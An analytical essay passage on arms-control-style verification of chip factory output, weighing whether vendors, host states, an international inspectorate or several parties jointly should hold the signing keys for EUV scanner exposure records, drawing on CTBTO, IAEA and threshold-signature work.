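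It is less clear whether a signing module needs an import licence. The law requires one only for products that can encrypt and that concern national security or the public interest, so a module that could only sign might be exempt. However, the official list described in Inside Privacy's *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export* includes machines whose main function is cryptographic computing, and a customs officer might reasonably put a signing module in that category. Officials have 45 working days to examine an application, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Encryption*, with no deadline if the case needs the State Council's approval. A factory without a certified spare might therefore wait nine weeks or more for a replacement module.

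The export rules could also restrict the Los Alamos procedure. China controls exports of security chips and key-management products, so a monitor might need a Chinese licence to take two modules home for dismantling. If it couldn't take them, the random selection would lose most of its value.

The records would come under other laws. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026 Comparisons*, a legal guide, the Data Security Law of 2021 treats data as a strategic and economic resource. Data that the authorities class as "important" generally needs a government security assessment before it leaves the country, and wafer counts from a leading chip factory could easily qualify. The cryptography law requires anyone sending state secrets over a network to use methods that are themselves state secrets. So if Beijing classified a military supplier's wafer counts, nobody could lawfully give a foreign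 inspector the means to check the signatures.

People abroad who handled the data might also face legal risk. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* reports that the changes extended regulators' reach overseas and allow asset freezes in severe cases. An inspectorate would want a written exemption for its staff.

None of this rules out an agreement, since a state that signs a treaty can change its laws to fit. But without explicit exemptions, Beijing could delay a module or block a shipment of records while claiming to follow ordinary procedure. A module with a Chinese chip, SM2 signatures and keys held in China would face far fewer obstacles.

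### How 1,000 wafers could disappear

The main objection to the host holding the keys is that it has the most to gain from a false record. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) observe in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* that an inspector must authenticate any equipment the host provides, and that processors are likely to be the hardest part to verify. If the host also controls the device keys, the inspector could examine the processor thoroughly and still receive forged records from another computer.

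In the earlier example, a factory's ten EUV scanners finish 250,000 wafers a year, at 20 exposures per wafer. If the agreement allows only 249,000 wafers, the host has to remove 20,000 exposures from the records to hide the excess, or 2,000 per scanner. That is 0.4% of each machine's work, about nine hours at 220 wafers an hour.

The host copies the records to an office computer and deletes 2,000 entries for each scanner. It renumbers the rest from 1 to 498,000 and labels the empty hours as maintenance. It then recalculates the hash chain and signs every altered record with the scanner's real device key.

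The monitor receives 4,980,000 records and runs Verify(p, m, s) on each, and every result is "valid". The record numbers have no gaps, every hash matches the record before it, and the certificates are genuine. At 20 records per wafer, the total is 249,000 wafers, exactly the limit. The missing 1,000 wafers could carry up to 65,000 of the largest chips, before accounting for defects.

The monitor could demand the latest hash every day, which would stop the host from rewriting the whole year's records in December. The host would then have to cheat during the year, by leaving exposures unsigned during a supposed maintenance shift. If it did this on all ten scanners in the same nine hours, an inspector arriving at a random time would have about a one in 1,000 chance of catching it. Checking deliveries of blank wafers would not help much either, because a 0.4% discrepancy could easily pass as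 scrap.

### What the host's signature would still be worth

A host signature has some value even when the monitor does not trust the host. MacArthur and colleagues describe most treaty monitoring as a declaration by the host that the monitor then checks. A signed exposure record can serve as that declaration. It commits the host to a specific claim, which the monitor can compare with any evidence that emerges later.

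Suppose a signed log shows scanner 7 idle for maintenance from 02:00 to 11:00 on 14 March. A year later, the monitor obtains service data showing that the scanner's light source used about 1.6 billion droplets of tin in those nine hours, as it would in full production. If ASML held the device key, the host could accuse ASML of forging the log. If the host alone controlled the key, it could not plausibly blame anyone else. It might still claim that a thief had used the key, so the agreement would need to hold the host responsible for everything signed before it reported a theft.

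The date needs protection too, because a host with the key can put any date on a record. The monitor should therefore keep its own copy of each day's final hash and return a signed receipt. The host then cannot replace an earlier log with a more favorable one after seeing the service data, and the monitor cannot claim that it received a different hash.

Detailed records are better evidence than totals. A signed annual figure of 249,000 wafers is a single claim that the host can defend with vague explanations about scrap. Nearly five million timed records have to be consistent with maintenance visits, power use, mask changes and the finished chips. A careful forger could make most of these fit, but would need more people to help, any of whom might reveal the forgery. The host would have reasons to keep the records short, and might insist on reviewing and redacting them before they left the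 factory.

This argument depends on outside evidence. If the monitor has no service data, no access to the finished chips and no informants, the host's signature shows only that the host stands by its own claim. A monitor with good inspection rights would get much more from the same signature, because it could catch the host in a specific lie. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, tried to reduce the dependence on outside evidence in nuclear test monitoring by having several parties sign the same data.

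### Separating the factory operator from the state

The host includes both the government and the company that runs the factory, and they may want different things. The company might exceed the limit for profit while the government tries to comply. Each could hold its own key, with the company's module signing each record and a government agency adding a second signature. The monitor would accept only records with both signatures.

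This would help against a dishonest company only if the agency had its own information. An official who countersigned whatever the factory sent would approve the 4,980,000 false records as readily as true ones. With a separate wafer counter or a resident inspector, the agency could notice the unrecorded shift and refuse to sign.

If the government ordered the cheating, a second signature would add little protection, especially in China. The National People's Congress placed all cryptography work under the leadership of the Communist Party and put a national department in charge of it. A Chinese chipmaker would find it very hard to refuse an instruction from the authorities that regulate its keys. An operator might resist in a country where companies regularly sue the government, though a secret national security order could be difficult to challenge there too.

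The second signature would be more useful for assigning blame. If a false record carried only the operator's signature, the government could claim the company had acted alone and promise to punish it. That claim would be harder to sustain if the government had also signed. The drawback is that either party could stop the records by refusing to sign, so the agreement would have to hold the state responsible for a missing government signature, whatever the company had done.

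## The case for an international inspectorate

An agreement could instead give the keys to an international inspectorate that neither sells scanners nor runs factories. It would answer to every party, so it would have neither a vendor's incentive to protect customers nor a host's incentive to evade a production limit. It could also certify Chinese-made scanners in the same way as ASML's.

The most important powers for an inspectorate to hold are issuing and revoking certificates. It would not need every power over the records. The signing modules would still generate their own device keys, so the parties would rely on the inspectorate mainly to certify that each public key belonged to a real scanner.

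### A worldwide network that signs its data

The nuclear test-ban network already works roughly like this. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and a preparatory commission in Vienna, known as CTBTO, runs stations that monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, and 89 states that host its facilities. The treaty has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The nine include the United States, China and Russia, though all three host stations.

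A country that secretly tested a nuclear bomb would have a strong motive to alter the data from monitoring stations on its territory. Sandia's 1996 report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* therefore recommended authenticating data at all critical stations and using public-key methods for treaties with many members. Under older methods, the same secret key makes and checks the authentication code, so any state able to check a station's data could also forge it.

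Two further Sandia papers worked towards a practical system. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a way to divide trust among several parties when keys are created and distributed. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* described two trials of signing hardware, one in a new system and one added to existing equipment. The second trial is encouraging for adding such hardware to scanners already in factories, though a scanner is much more complicated than a seismometer.

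*Experiences of Establishing Trust in a Distributed System*, a workshop paper by Crawford and Chadwick (2004), describes an unnamed organisation that monitored "environmental information" worldwide for governments that did not trust one another. Its stations measured compounds in the atmosphere and vibrations in the oceans and the earth. One of its worries was that a state might pass off a rival's chemical or nuclear accident as hostile military activity.

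This is almost certainly the test-ban body, the CTBTO. Crawford used to be chief information security officer of its data centre, according to his RSA Conference speaker biography, *Scott Crawford*. The date and the signature standard also match. Crawford and Chadwick's project began in early 1999 and used the Digital Signature Standard (DSS), an American government standard. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by CTBTO staff Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, gives 1999 as the year the CTBTO adopted DSS.

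### Creating a key in front of witnesses

In Crawford and Chadwick's design, a team generates the key pair at the station with observers present. If the team is satisfied that nothing went wrong, it sends the public key to a key management centre in one or more messages that the observers sign with their own private keys.

At the centre, a group of officers checks the observers' signatures and looks for other evidence that they were at the station. If at least m of the n officers approve, the centre's computer signs a certificate for the new public key. The data centre uses that certificate to check everything the station sends, and the member states' data centres can repeat the checks.

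Crawford and Chadwick do not give values for m and n. If a chip inspectorate required signatures from three of five officers, a state that wanted to certify a laptop as a scanner would have to corrupt the observers or steal their keys, and then deceive or corrupt three officers from different countries. If a vendor were in charge, the state might have to deceive or corrupt only a few employees of one company.

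A device normally requests a certificate by signing the request with its new private key, which proves that it holds the key. Some sensors deep underground or on the seabed were too limited to do this, so the observers at the site also had to read out the bare public key and vouch for it. A scanner's signing module could sign its own request, but a laptop could sign one too, so somebody would still have to see which machine had generated the key.

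Keys in this system last at least five years. To replace one, the station uses its current key to countersign the request for a new certificate. Some stations cannot hold two keys at once, so they start signing with the new key immediately, and nobody can authenticate their data until the certificate arrives. If the certificate took a day to arrive, a scanner exposing 220 wafers an hour would process 5,280 wafers whose data nobody could yet authenticate.

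The weakest part of the design in 2004 was the control of commands. A station would carry out signed instructions, including one to generate a new key. Crawford and Chadwick wanted to require more than one person to issue each command, but the developers had not yet built that feature. A station that had not received notice of a revocation might have carried out commands from someone who had lost their authority. The designers limited the damage by allowing each person to command no more than a "significant minority" of the sites.

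That limit would be far too loose for scanners. An officer who could install software on 60 of the world's 314 EUV scanners could falsify the output of several factories. The inspectorate would need to require several approvals for every software change from the first day.

### Why the designers rejected quorum signatures

The test-ban designers considered quorum signatures, which several key holders make together. They decided against using them for the stations' signatures because this would have complicated operations at the source of the data. Quorum signatures seemed more suitable for certificates, which the centre issues only occasionally.

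However, the technology was immature. Crawford and Chadwick cite a 1996 analysis that found serious weaknesses in some quorum systems. In one, two dishonest members could forge a signature even if the rules required many more to take part. In another, a single member could influence how the key was created and learn the whole secret. A 1997 review found no practical quorum version of DSS.

Several member states insisted on DSS for political reasons. Governments still restricted encryption exports at the time, and the main alternative, RSA, could encrypt messages as well as sign them. DSS could in principle only sign, so an international body could install it around the world without spreading encryption. The designers briefly considered using a quorum method for the certificates and DSS for the data, but decided mixing the two would cause too many problems.

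The test-ban body therefore replaced the mathematics with an office procedure in which officers approve a request and one ordinary issuing key signs it. This protects against a dishonest officer but protects less well against someone who gains control of the issuing key, since that person could sign certificates without the officers' approval. The body tried to prevent this by forbidding anyone to work alone with critical equipment and by distributing backups of the keys. These precautions work only if the staff keep following them.

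The objections mostly concerned the methods available in the 1990s. Cryptographers have since developed practical quorum signatures, so a chip inspectorate would not have to make the same choice.

### A qualified success

About five years after the project began, only a quarter to a third of the monitoring sites were sending signed data. At least six contractors around the world had worked on the specifications, and different kinds of stations needed different signing systems. Some software tools did not support DSS signatures in the required message format, so the contractors had to agree on their own adaptation.

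Crawford and Chadwick interviewed the system's users and found that those who understood it thought it worked, but disliked the extra procedures, the computing load and the awkward software. Those who understood it less well tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit. Even explaining public and private keys to the staff had been difficult. Surveys that might have measured these opinions were still under way.

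Crawford and Chadwick called the system a "qualified success". Crawford had helped to build it, so the verdict is not independent, though it is more modest than one might expect from a designer. They concluded that trust came from the number of stations, the variety of measurements and the many participants from different countries, rather than from the signatures alone. The organisation had all of these before it signed anything.

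This conclusion is less reassuring for scanners. Seismometers in many countries detect an underground nuclear explosion, so if a host forged its own station's data, they would conflict with data from neighbouring countries. Nothing outside the factory records when a scanner exposes a wafer. If someone certified a false key for a scanner, it could corrupt the only direct record of what that machine had done, whereas a seismic network with one false key would still have data from its other stations. A chip inspectorate would therefore need other evidence from inside the factory, such as counts of finished chips.

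The member states also refused to let the organisation judge on their behalf whether the data were genuine or what they proved. It collects and authenticates the data, and each government draws its own conclusions. A chip inspectorate could work the same way. It would confirm that a factory's records came from certified scanners, and Washington and Beijing would each decide whether the factory had broken the limit. This would make the inspectorate less powerful, but probably easier for both governments to accept.

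### Who operates the station keys in 2026

Signing has since become a normal requirement. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) report in *CTBTO* that a new station must meet data authentication requirements before the CTBTO certifies it. The private key is kept in a tamper-resistant device at the station, and the CTBTO runs the system that manages the keys and certificates.

China has therefore accepted data signing under a foreign-run system, which its laws might seem to discourage. In 2025 the CTBTO certified another station there, IS16, which monitors infrasound. Certification requires a station to sign its data under a system run from Vienna. Infrasound data is much less sensitive than a chip factory's output, but the precedent suggests that Beijing objects less to foreign certificates in general than to what a particular device might reveal.

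The hardware has needed more attention than the original designers expected. By 2019, according to Miljanovic and colleagues, the original hash function and key length were no longer secure enough, and CTBTO was moving to ECDSA. The maker of its preferred signing device had announced the end of production in 2017. The replacement cost €56 instead of more than €1,000, which suggests signing hardware for a scanner could be cheap too. Miljanovic and colleagues also reported that handling keys and certificates often caused problems when setting up stations. Slides from CTBTO (2024) still listed failure to meet technical requirements, including authentication, among the reasons for upgrading a station.

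Local staff now do much of the work of managing station keys. In April 2026 CTBTO held a three-day course in Austria for operators whom member states had nominated for this role. According to the course description, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, participants would learn to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them. (PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system of keys and certificates.) The description does not mention observers, so it is unclear whether anyone still has to watch the operators do this.

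The arrangement in 2026 is partly host-run, since a host's nominee can create the device key while the organisation in Vienna controls the certificate. This is sensible for a remote station because nobody from Vienna can visit every time a card fails. In a chip factory, though, an unobserved operator could generate the key on another computer and keep a copy. An inspectorate that let operators generate keys unobserved to save on travel would give up the best protection in the original design.

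### Cameras and borrowed instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is a closer comparison than the test-ban network because it works inside facilities that hosts consider sensitive. Its modern surveillance cameras sign and encrypt pictures inside a housing that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. The plant operator has the camera on site for years but cannot replace its pictures with old ones without breaking the signature or the housing.

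Cameras are the easy case because the agency supplies them. Inspectors also need many measurements from instruments that belong to the plant, such as the scales that weigh uranium cylinders. Installing a second set would cost more and might disrupt production. The agency can share the operator's equipment, but it must then verify independently that the readings are correct. For example, inspectors can put a known weight on the scales and then seal the cables.

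Sandia and the European Commission developed another approach, a junction box that copies the signal from an operator's instrument before it reaches the operator's computer, then signs the copy. The operator keeps using the original signal. A similar box could sit between a scanner's wafer sensor and its main computer and let the inspectorate collect a signed wafer count without changing ASML's software or seeing most of the machine's data.

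The box would still depend on the sensor that feeds it, so inspectors would have to test the whole path from sensor to box. They might choose 50 wafers at random, watch the scanner expose them and compare their own count with the box's. A hidden switch in the scanner could defeat such a test.

### Iran's sealed recordings

Controlling a camera's keys can be of little use if the host country keeps the recordings, as Iran showed in 2021. Its parliament had passed a law to reduce cooperation with the IAEA unless other countries lifted sanctions. On 21 February, two days before the reduction took effect, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reached a temporary understanding with Iran in Tehran. Some of the agency's cameras and other instruments would continue to record, but Iran would keep the recordings. It would hand them over if sanctions were lifted within three months and erase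 them otherwise.

Iran and the agency extended the understanding by a month in May, and it expired in June. In September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the memory cards, which would stay in Iran, sealed by both sides. The agency could be fairly confident that nobody had altered the recordings, but it could not look at them.

Seals also could not repair a gap in the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring record. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts, destroyed one of the agency's four cameras and damaged another. Iran removed all four, and when inspectors later examined the remains of the destroyed camera, its recording was missing. Iran suggested that the attackers might have used the cameras to spy on the site, but Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected that suggestion.

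In June 2022, after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuous knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had produced and could not restore it. Even a perfect record of later production would not have shown how many centrifuges Iran had built during the gap. Losing count of wafers would create a very similar problem.

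The obvious precaution for a scanner is to send its records out of the factory every day instead of storing them for collection. If a host insists on keeping the detailed records, sending out a daily hash of them would stop the host from altering them unnoticed, but the host could still refuse to produce them. Because no arrangement of signing keys can force a state to hand over records, the agreement would have to specify in advance how many days a state can go without supplying them before it is in violation.

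### Inspectors as spies, suspects and targets

The best-known abuse of an inspectorate took place in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had placed agents and equipment among the inspectors for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The agents worked as technicians on the commission's remote cameras and hid antennas in the equipment that relayed the pictures. According to the newspaper, the commission's leaders did not know about the eavesdropping.

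For years, Iraq had accused inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission, of spying. The accusation was partly true, though many outsiders had treated it as an excuse for obstructing the inspectors, which Iraq was also doing. UNSCOM had itself made inspection harder to distinguish from spying by using eavesdropping equipment from friendly governments to find out what Iraq was hiding. Its inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and never returned.

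The technicians in Iraq had the same kind of access that an inspectorate's engineers would have to signing modules. A host would therefore have good reason to examine the inspectorate's equipment as carefully as it would a rival state's. It could apply the random selection procedure from Los Alamos to every module and replacement part. UNSCOM had relied heavily on experts lent by governments, so after the affair the United Nations employed the staff of its successor, UNMOVIC, directly. This makes divided loyalty less likely, although an intelligence service can recruit a UN employee too.

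Even unproven accusations can do damage. In June 2025 Iran said documents it had obtained from Israel showed the IAEA sharing confidential information with the Israelis. On 12 June the agency's board declared that Iran was violating its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, of having prepared the way for the attack. In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which then withdrew its remaining inspectors from the country.

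No independent evidence seems to have confirmed that the agency passed secrets to Israel, but its reports did contain information about Iranian facilities, some of which Israel bombed. A host could see a risk in this even if it believed every inspector was honest, because records showing which scanners are used most would help anyone planning sabotage or an air strike. That is a reason to give the inspectorate only the detail it needs.

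Outsiders may also try to steal the information. In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, in The Hague. The boot contained an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Britain and on a suspected chemical attack in Syria. Dutch military intelligence caught the four men in the act, and the Netherlands expelled them. Russia denied any wrongdoing.

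An attack like the one on the OPCW should not be able to reach an issuing key on a computer with no network connection, but it might reach the officers' email, observers' travel plans or the wafer counts of every factory in the agreement. Those counts would make the inspectorate a more attractive target than any single chipmaker. The OPCW was fortunate that its host country's intelligence service was watching, and a chip inspectorate would need a host with similar abilities that both the United States and China could tolerate.

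Member states can quietly weaken an inspectorate by not paying for it. By the end of 2025, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, down from around 95% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 member states had paid in full. A chip agreement might depend on a few rich members for funding. If a member that provided a third of the budget stopped paying, the inspectorate might have to cut the visits its certificates depend on.

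### What a chip inspectorate would need

No chip inspectorate exists, and the technical body in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is only a proposal. The test-ban body gives some idea of how large an inspectorate would need to be. At the end of 2025 it had 325 staff, 218 of them in verification, including 103 in the data centre division and 78 in the division that looks after the monitoring stations. Its budget for the year was $139.3 million, or about $430,000 per staff member, including equipment and contracts.

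A chip inspectorate could either visit factories or station inspectors in them permanently. If two inspectors spent two days with each of the 314 EUV scanners four times a year, the visits would take about 5,000 working days a year. That would require about 50 inspectors, if each could manage 100 days a year in the field. Keeping two inspectors on duty day and night in each of 20 factories would require about 200, because it takes about five people to fill one post around the clock.

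The table adds 80 people to look after the modules, roughly as many as the test-ban body has for its stations. It adds only 40 for data and keys, since counting wafers is easier than distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. Support staff and costs are in the same proportions as at the test-ban body.

| | Quarterly visits | Resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 50 | 200 |
| Equipment staff | 80 | 80 |
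| Data and key staff | 40 | 40 |
| Support staff | about 80 | about 160 |
| Total | about 250 | about 480 |
| Annual cost | about $110 million | about $205 million |

These figures are rough and probably low, because experienced chip engineers are expensive. Including DUV scanners would raise them, since visiting another 1,000 machines at the same rate would take 160 more inspectors. Even so, the larger budget in the table is only slightly more than the price of one EUV scanner, so money should not be the main obstacle for states serious about an agreement.

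Finding the right people would be harder. The inspectorate would need engineers who know where a scanner's wafer signal comes from, and others who can tell rework from hidden production. It would also need specialists to take apart signing modules and examine their chips and software, and officers to run the issuing key. Most people who know scanners that well have worked for ASML, a competitor or a chipmaker. A factory in Taiwan might not welcome an inspector who had recently left Samsung. Long bans on returning to the industry would help, but they would also put off good applicants.

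A host could exploit the shortage of expert inspectors. States may refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced, about a third of the core group working there, according to Grossi. If only ten of a chip inspectorate's 50 inspectors understood EUV scanners, a host could seriously weaken inspections by refusing a handful of them. The agreement would need to limit such refusals, or at least require the host to accept an equally qualified replacement before the next visit is due.

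## The case for several parties jointly

If a vendor, a host state or an inspectorate held all the keys, it could forge or block records on its own, and so could anyone who bribed, coerced or hacked it. If rivals shared control, anyone who wanted to cheat would need help from the other side. The rivals could each sign every record, hold shares of a single key, or divide the powers so that, for example, whoever approves software cannot also issue certificates.

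### A signature from every party

The most complete plan for joint signing comes from nuclear monitoring. Simmons presented it in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) as the result of nearly two decades of work at Sandia. He assumed that the host and the monitor each expect the other to cheat, and chained together two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed.

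On a scanner in China, the host, the United States and the inspectorate might each supply a signing module. The exposure record m would pass through the three modules in turn:

s₁ = Sign(d₁, H(m))

s₂ = Sign(d₂, H(m, s₁))

s₃ = Sign(d₃, H(m, s₁, s₂))

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the device keys in the Chinese, American and inspectorate modules. Everyone receives the record with its three signatures and accepts it only if all three are valid. No party has to keep any of the data secret from the others, so China can read whatever leaves its factory.

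If China deleted 2,000 exposures and renumbered the rest, it could re-sign the altered records with d₁ but not with d₂ or d₃. An American official who wanted to frame the factory would lack d₁. Simmons claimed that a forgery could go undetected only if all the parties took part in it.

The signatures can also persuade outsiders. Suppose a year of signed records shows that the factory exceeded its limit, and China tells an arbitration panel that the United States fabricated them. The panel would not have to trust either government, because the records carry a signature from China's own module that the United States could not have forged. China would have to explain how that signature got there.

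China might reply that a defecting official had stolen its key. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security textbook (Anderson 2020), describes how test-ban sensors were designed to prevent this excuse. Each sensor package generated its keys internally after both sides had sealed it, so no official ever had a key to steal. A party could also try to discredit old records by publishing its own key, but the other parties would still have their own modules' signatures on those records.

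One weakness of the scheme in a chip factory is that all three modules would sit in the host's building for years. A host that extracted both d₂ and d₃ could forge any signature, so the foreign modules would need to be as tamper-resistant as in any other arrangement.

The sensors also differ. Simmons assumed that a trustworthy sensor already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. This was reasonable for a seismometer. Anderson explains that the designers put it in a steel tube and concreted it into a borehole, where it would register most attempts to tamper with it. A scanner's wafer sensor is inside a machine that engineers open regularly, and adding modules does not stop an operator from disconnecting the sensor or feeding it false inputs.

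Cost is a weak objection to this scheme. If each party offered 12 candidate modules per scanner for random selection, the 314 EUV scanners would need about 11,300 units. At a hypothetical €1,000 each, they would cost €11.3 million, less than a tenth of the price of one EUV scanner.

Reliability would be a bigger problem. If each module worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, at least one of the three would be out of order for about 26 hours a year. In the earlier example, a host needed only nine hours per scanner to hide 1,000 wafers. Accepting two signatures during a repair would close the gap, but would also let two parties forge a record whenever the third party's module was broken. A certified spare for each module would be safer.

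### Processors that watch each other

Recent work on verifying AI agreements follows the same principle with different hardware. Naci Cankaya and four colleagues wanted to monitor an AI data centre's traffic without any chip that both sides would have to trust. Cankaya argues in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that arms-control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust.

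Their design sends the traffic through optical fibre. A processor turns it into hashes for the monitor, and passive splitters copy the light entering and leaving that processor. Each side then repeats the calculation on a processor that it alone trusts and compares the results. A splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, with no transistors or software that could hide a backdoor. Other optical parts let light travel in only one direction, so an observer can't interfere with the signal.

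On a scanner, a splitter could give the host's module and the monitor's module the same wafer signal. The host could also use a splitter to copy everything the monitor's module sent out. A scanner produces only about 220 short records an hour, whereas Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would need a 400-gigabit connection. Slow, simple processors would therefore be enough for a scanner, and they are easier to inspect.

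The team has so far tested the design only in simulation. The splitter also still depends on Simmons's assumption, because some component inside the scanner has to turn the sensor's reading into light, and both sides would receive identical copies of a false reading. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the California research institute MIRI, proposes repeating calculations on several different trusted devices, which has the same limitation.

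### Shares of a single key

Requiring every party to sign gives each one a veto. Secret sharing allows a looser rule, such as letting any three of five parties sign. Anderson writes that Blakley and Shamir invented it independently in 1979, and that the problem of controlling nuclear weapons after an attack on the leadership helped to inspire it.

Suppose any two of three parties should be able to recover the number 7. A dealer chooses the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, which equals 7 at x = 0, and gives the parties the values f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore f(0), but one point is not enough, because lines through it can have any value at x = 0. To require three parties, the dealer uses a parabola, and to require k parties, a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.

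Whoever recovered a signing key this way would then have the whole key. Quorum signatures avoid that. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one of the best-known methods. If v is the issuing key and party i holds the share vᵢ, any k shares combine as

v = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ

The multipliers λ depend only on which parties take part. In the small example, the first and third parties have multipliers of 3/2 and −1/2, and 3/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 22 = 7. FROST makes a type of signature called a Schnorr signature, which includes the number

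z = r + c·v

where r is a one-time random number and c is a hash that depends on the message. Each party can calculate its own part, zᵢ = rᵢ + c·λᵢ·vᵢ, and the parts add up to z without anyone assembling v.

Signing with FROST takes two rounds. Each party first picks two one-time numbers and publishes commitments to them, which fix the numbers without revealing them. A coordinator then sends everyone the certificate and all the commitments, collects each party's part of the signature and adds the parts together. FROST mixes each party's two numbers in a way that prevents forgeries to which earlier schemes were vulnerable. The finished signature passes the same check as one made by a single person, so monitors need no special software.

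If one of the chosen signers refuses or sends a bad part, the signing attempt fails. The coordinator can trace a bad part to its sender and start again with other signers. Connolly and colleagues leave the creation of the shares to other protocols and describe a trusted dealer only for reference. A dealer would know the whole key, at least briefly, so parties to a chip agreement would need a method for generating the shares together.

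### Colluders and refusers

Under a k-of-n rule, any k holders can sign a certificate, so forging one takes k colluders. Blocking all signing takes n − k + 1 holders who refuse, because that leaves only k − 1 to sign.

| Rule | Colluders needed to forge | Refusers needed to block | Absences it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With n seats, the number of colluders needed to forge a signature and the number of refusers needed to block one always add up to n + 1, or six with five seats. Requiring one more signature therefore means that forgery takes one more colluder and deadlock takes one fewer refuser.

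The risk that keyholders will refuse to sign is a good reason to use quorums only for rare decisions, such as issuing certificates. If every exposure record needed a quorum, two refusers under a 4-of-5 rule could stop all the evidence within minutes. If only certificates need one, the modules already in the scanners keep signing during a dispute, and the dispute does no harm until a module fails and no certified spare is left.

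### Three seats in one alliance

The arithmetic assumes that the holders decide independently. Suppose the five seats for an ASML scanner in China belong to ASML, its home state (the Netherlands), the United States, the host state (China) and the inspectorate. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the first three could together certify a laptop in Virginia as a scanner in China and use it to sign records of exposures that never happened. China and the inspectorate, with only two votes, could not block the certificate. The same three holders could also refuse every certificate that China's factories asked for.

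Washington was accusing ASML of bad faith in June 2026, so these three would not always act together. But China could not safely count on their disagreements to last.

A 4-of-5 rule would force the three to win over either China or the inspectorate. It would also let any two of the five block a certificate, so ASML and the Netherlands could leave a Chinese factory without a replacement module. Under a 5-of-5 rule, China could prevent any false certificate by refusing to sign, but each of the other four could also block a genuine one.

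With a different scanner or factory location, one side could hold enough seats to approve an attestation alone. If a Chinese-made scanner were installed in China, China would control the seats of the vendor, the vendor's home state and the host. Those three seats would let it certify its own laptop under a 3-of-5 rule. If an ASML scanner were installed in Arizona, the United States would hold both its own seat and the host's. Together with ASML and the Netherlands, that would put four seats on one side, enough even under a 4-of-5 rule.

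Shares of the signing key would be better assigned by opposing interest than by job title. Secret sharing can require particular combinations of holders to act together. Anderson gives the example of a weapon that any two ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm. A chip agreement could similarly require the host, the inspectorate and at least one party from the opposing side to sign together.

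Any rule for joint signing either lets the other parties certify a key without the host's approval or gives the host a veto. The veto is of little use to the host for certificates on its own scanners, because blocking them only leaves its own factory without valid records.

### Quorums that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could work out private keys from public keys in ECDSA and in Schnorr systems, including FROST, so an agreement meant to last decades should plan for that. The American standards agency NIST has standardised ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, but splitting an ML-DSA key among several parties is difficult. A signer has to discard some signing attempts because they would reveal something about the key, and a group has to agree to discard an attempt without any member seeing it.

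By 2026 several teams had found ways for multiple parties to produce ML-DSA signatures jointly. *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, presents a method for up to six parties in which each sends between 21 and 1,050 kilobytes per signature on average. The method stays secure even if most of the parties are dishonest, and ordinary ML-DSA software accepts the signatures. Niot's 2026 talk on the method, *Mithril*, reported signing times of under a second between computers around the world, which would easily be fast enough for certificates.

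*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) allows any number of parties but caps each key at about 2¹⁴ (16,384) signatures, because each signature leaks a little information about the key. A scanner signing 220 records an hour would reach the cap in about three days. An issuing key that signed ten certificates a year for each of the 314 EUV scanners would last more than five years.

The fully distributed version of TALUS also needs at least 2k − 1 parties and an honest majority. Five parties are enough if three must sign, but if four must sign, it needs seven. Quorus, a competing proposal, also assumes an honest majority and takes 16 to 29 rounds of messages, by Kao and Chang's count. China could not assume an honest majority if three of the five seats belonged to one alliance. The method of Celi and colleagues suits a chip agreement better.

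None of these is a standard yet. NIST held three rounds of preview talks in 2026. Teams listed 60 proposals for them, including Mithril, Quorus, TALUS and FROST, though many concern encryption or other tools. Deadlines for the full submissions were to follow the last round, which ended in October. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Teixeira D'Aguiar Norton Brandao and Peralta, 2026) says that a public analysis will then support a report that may recommend further steps.

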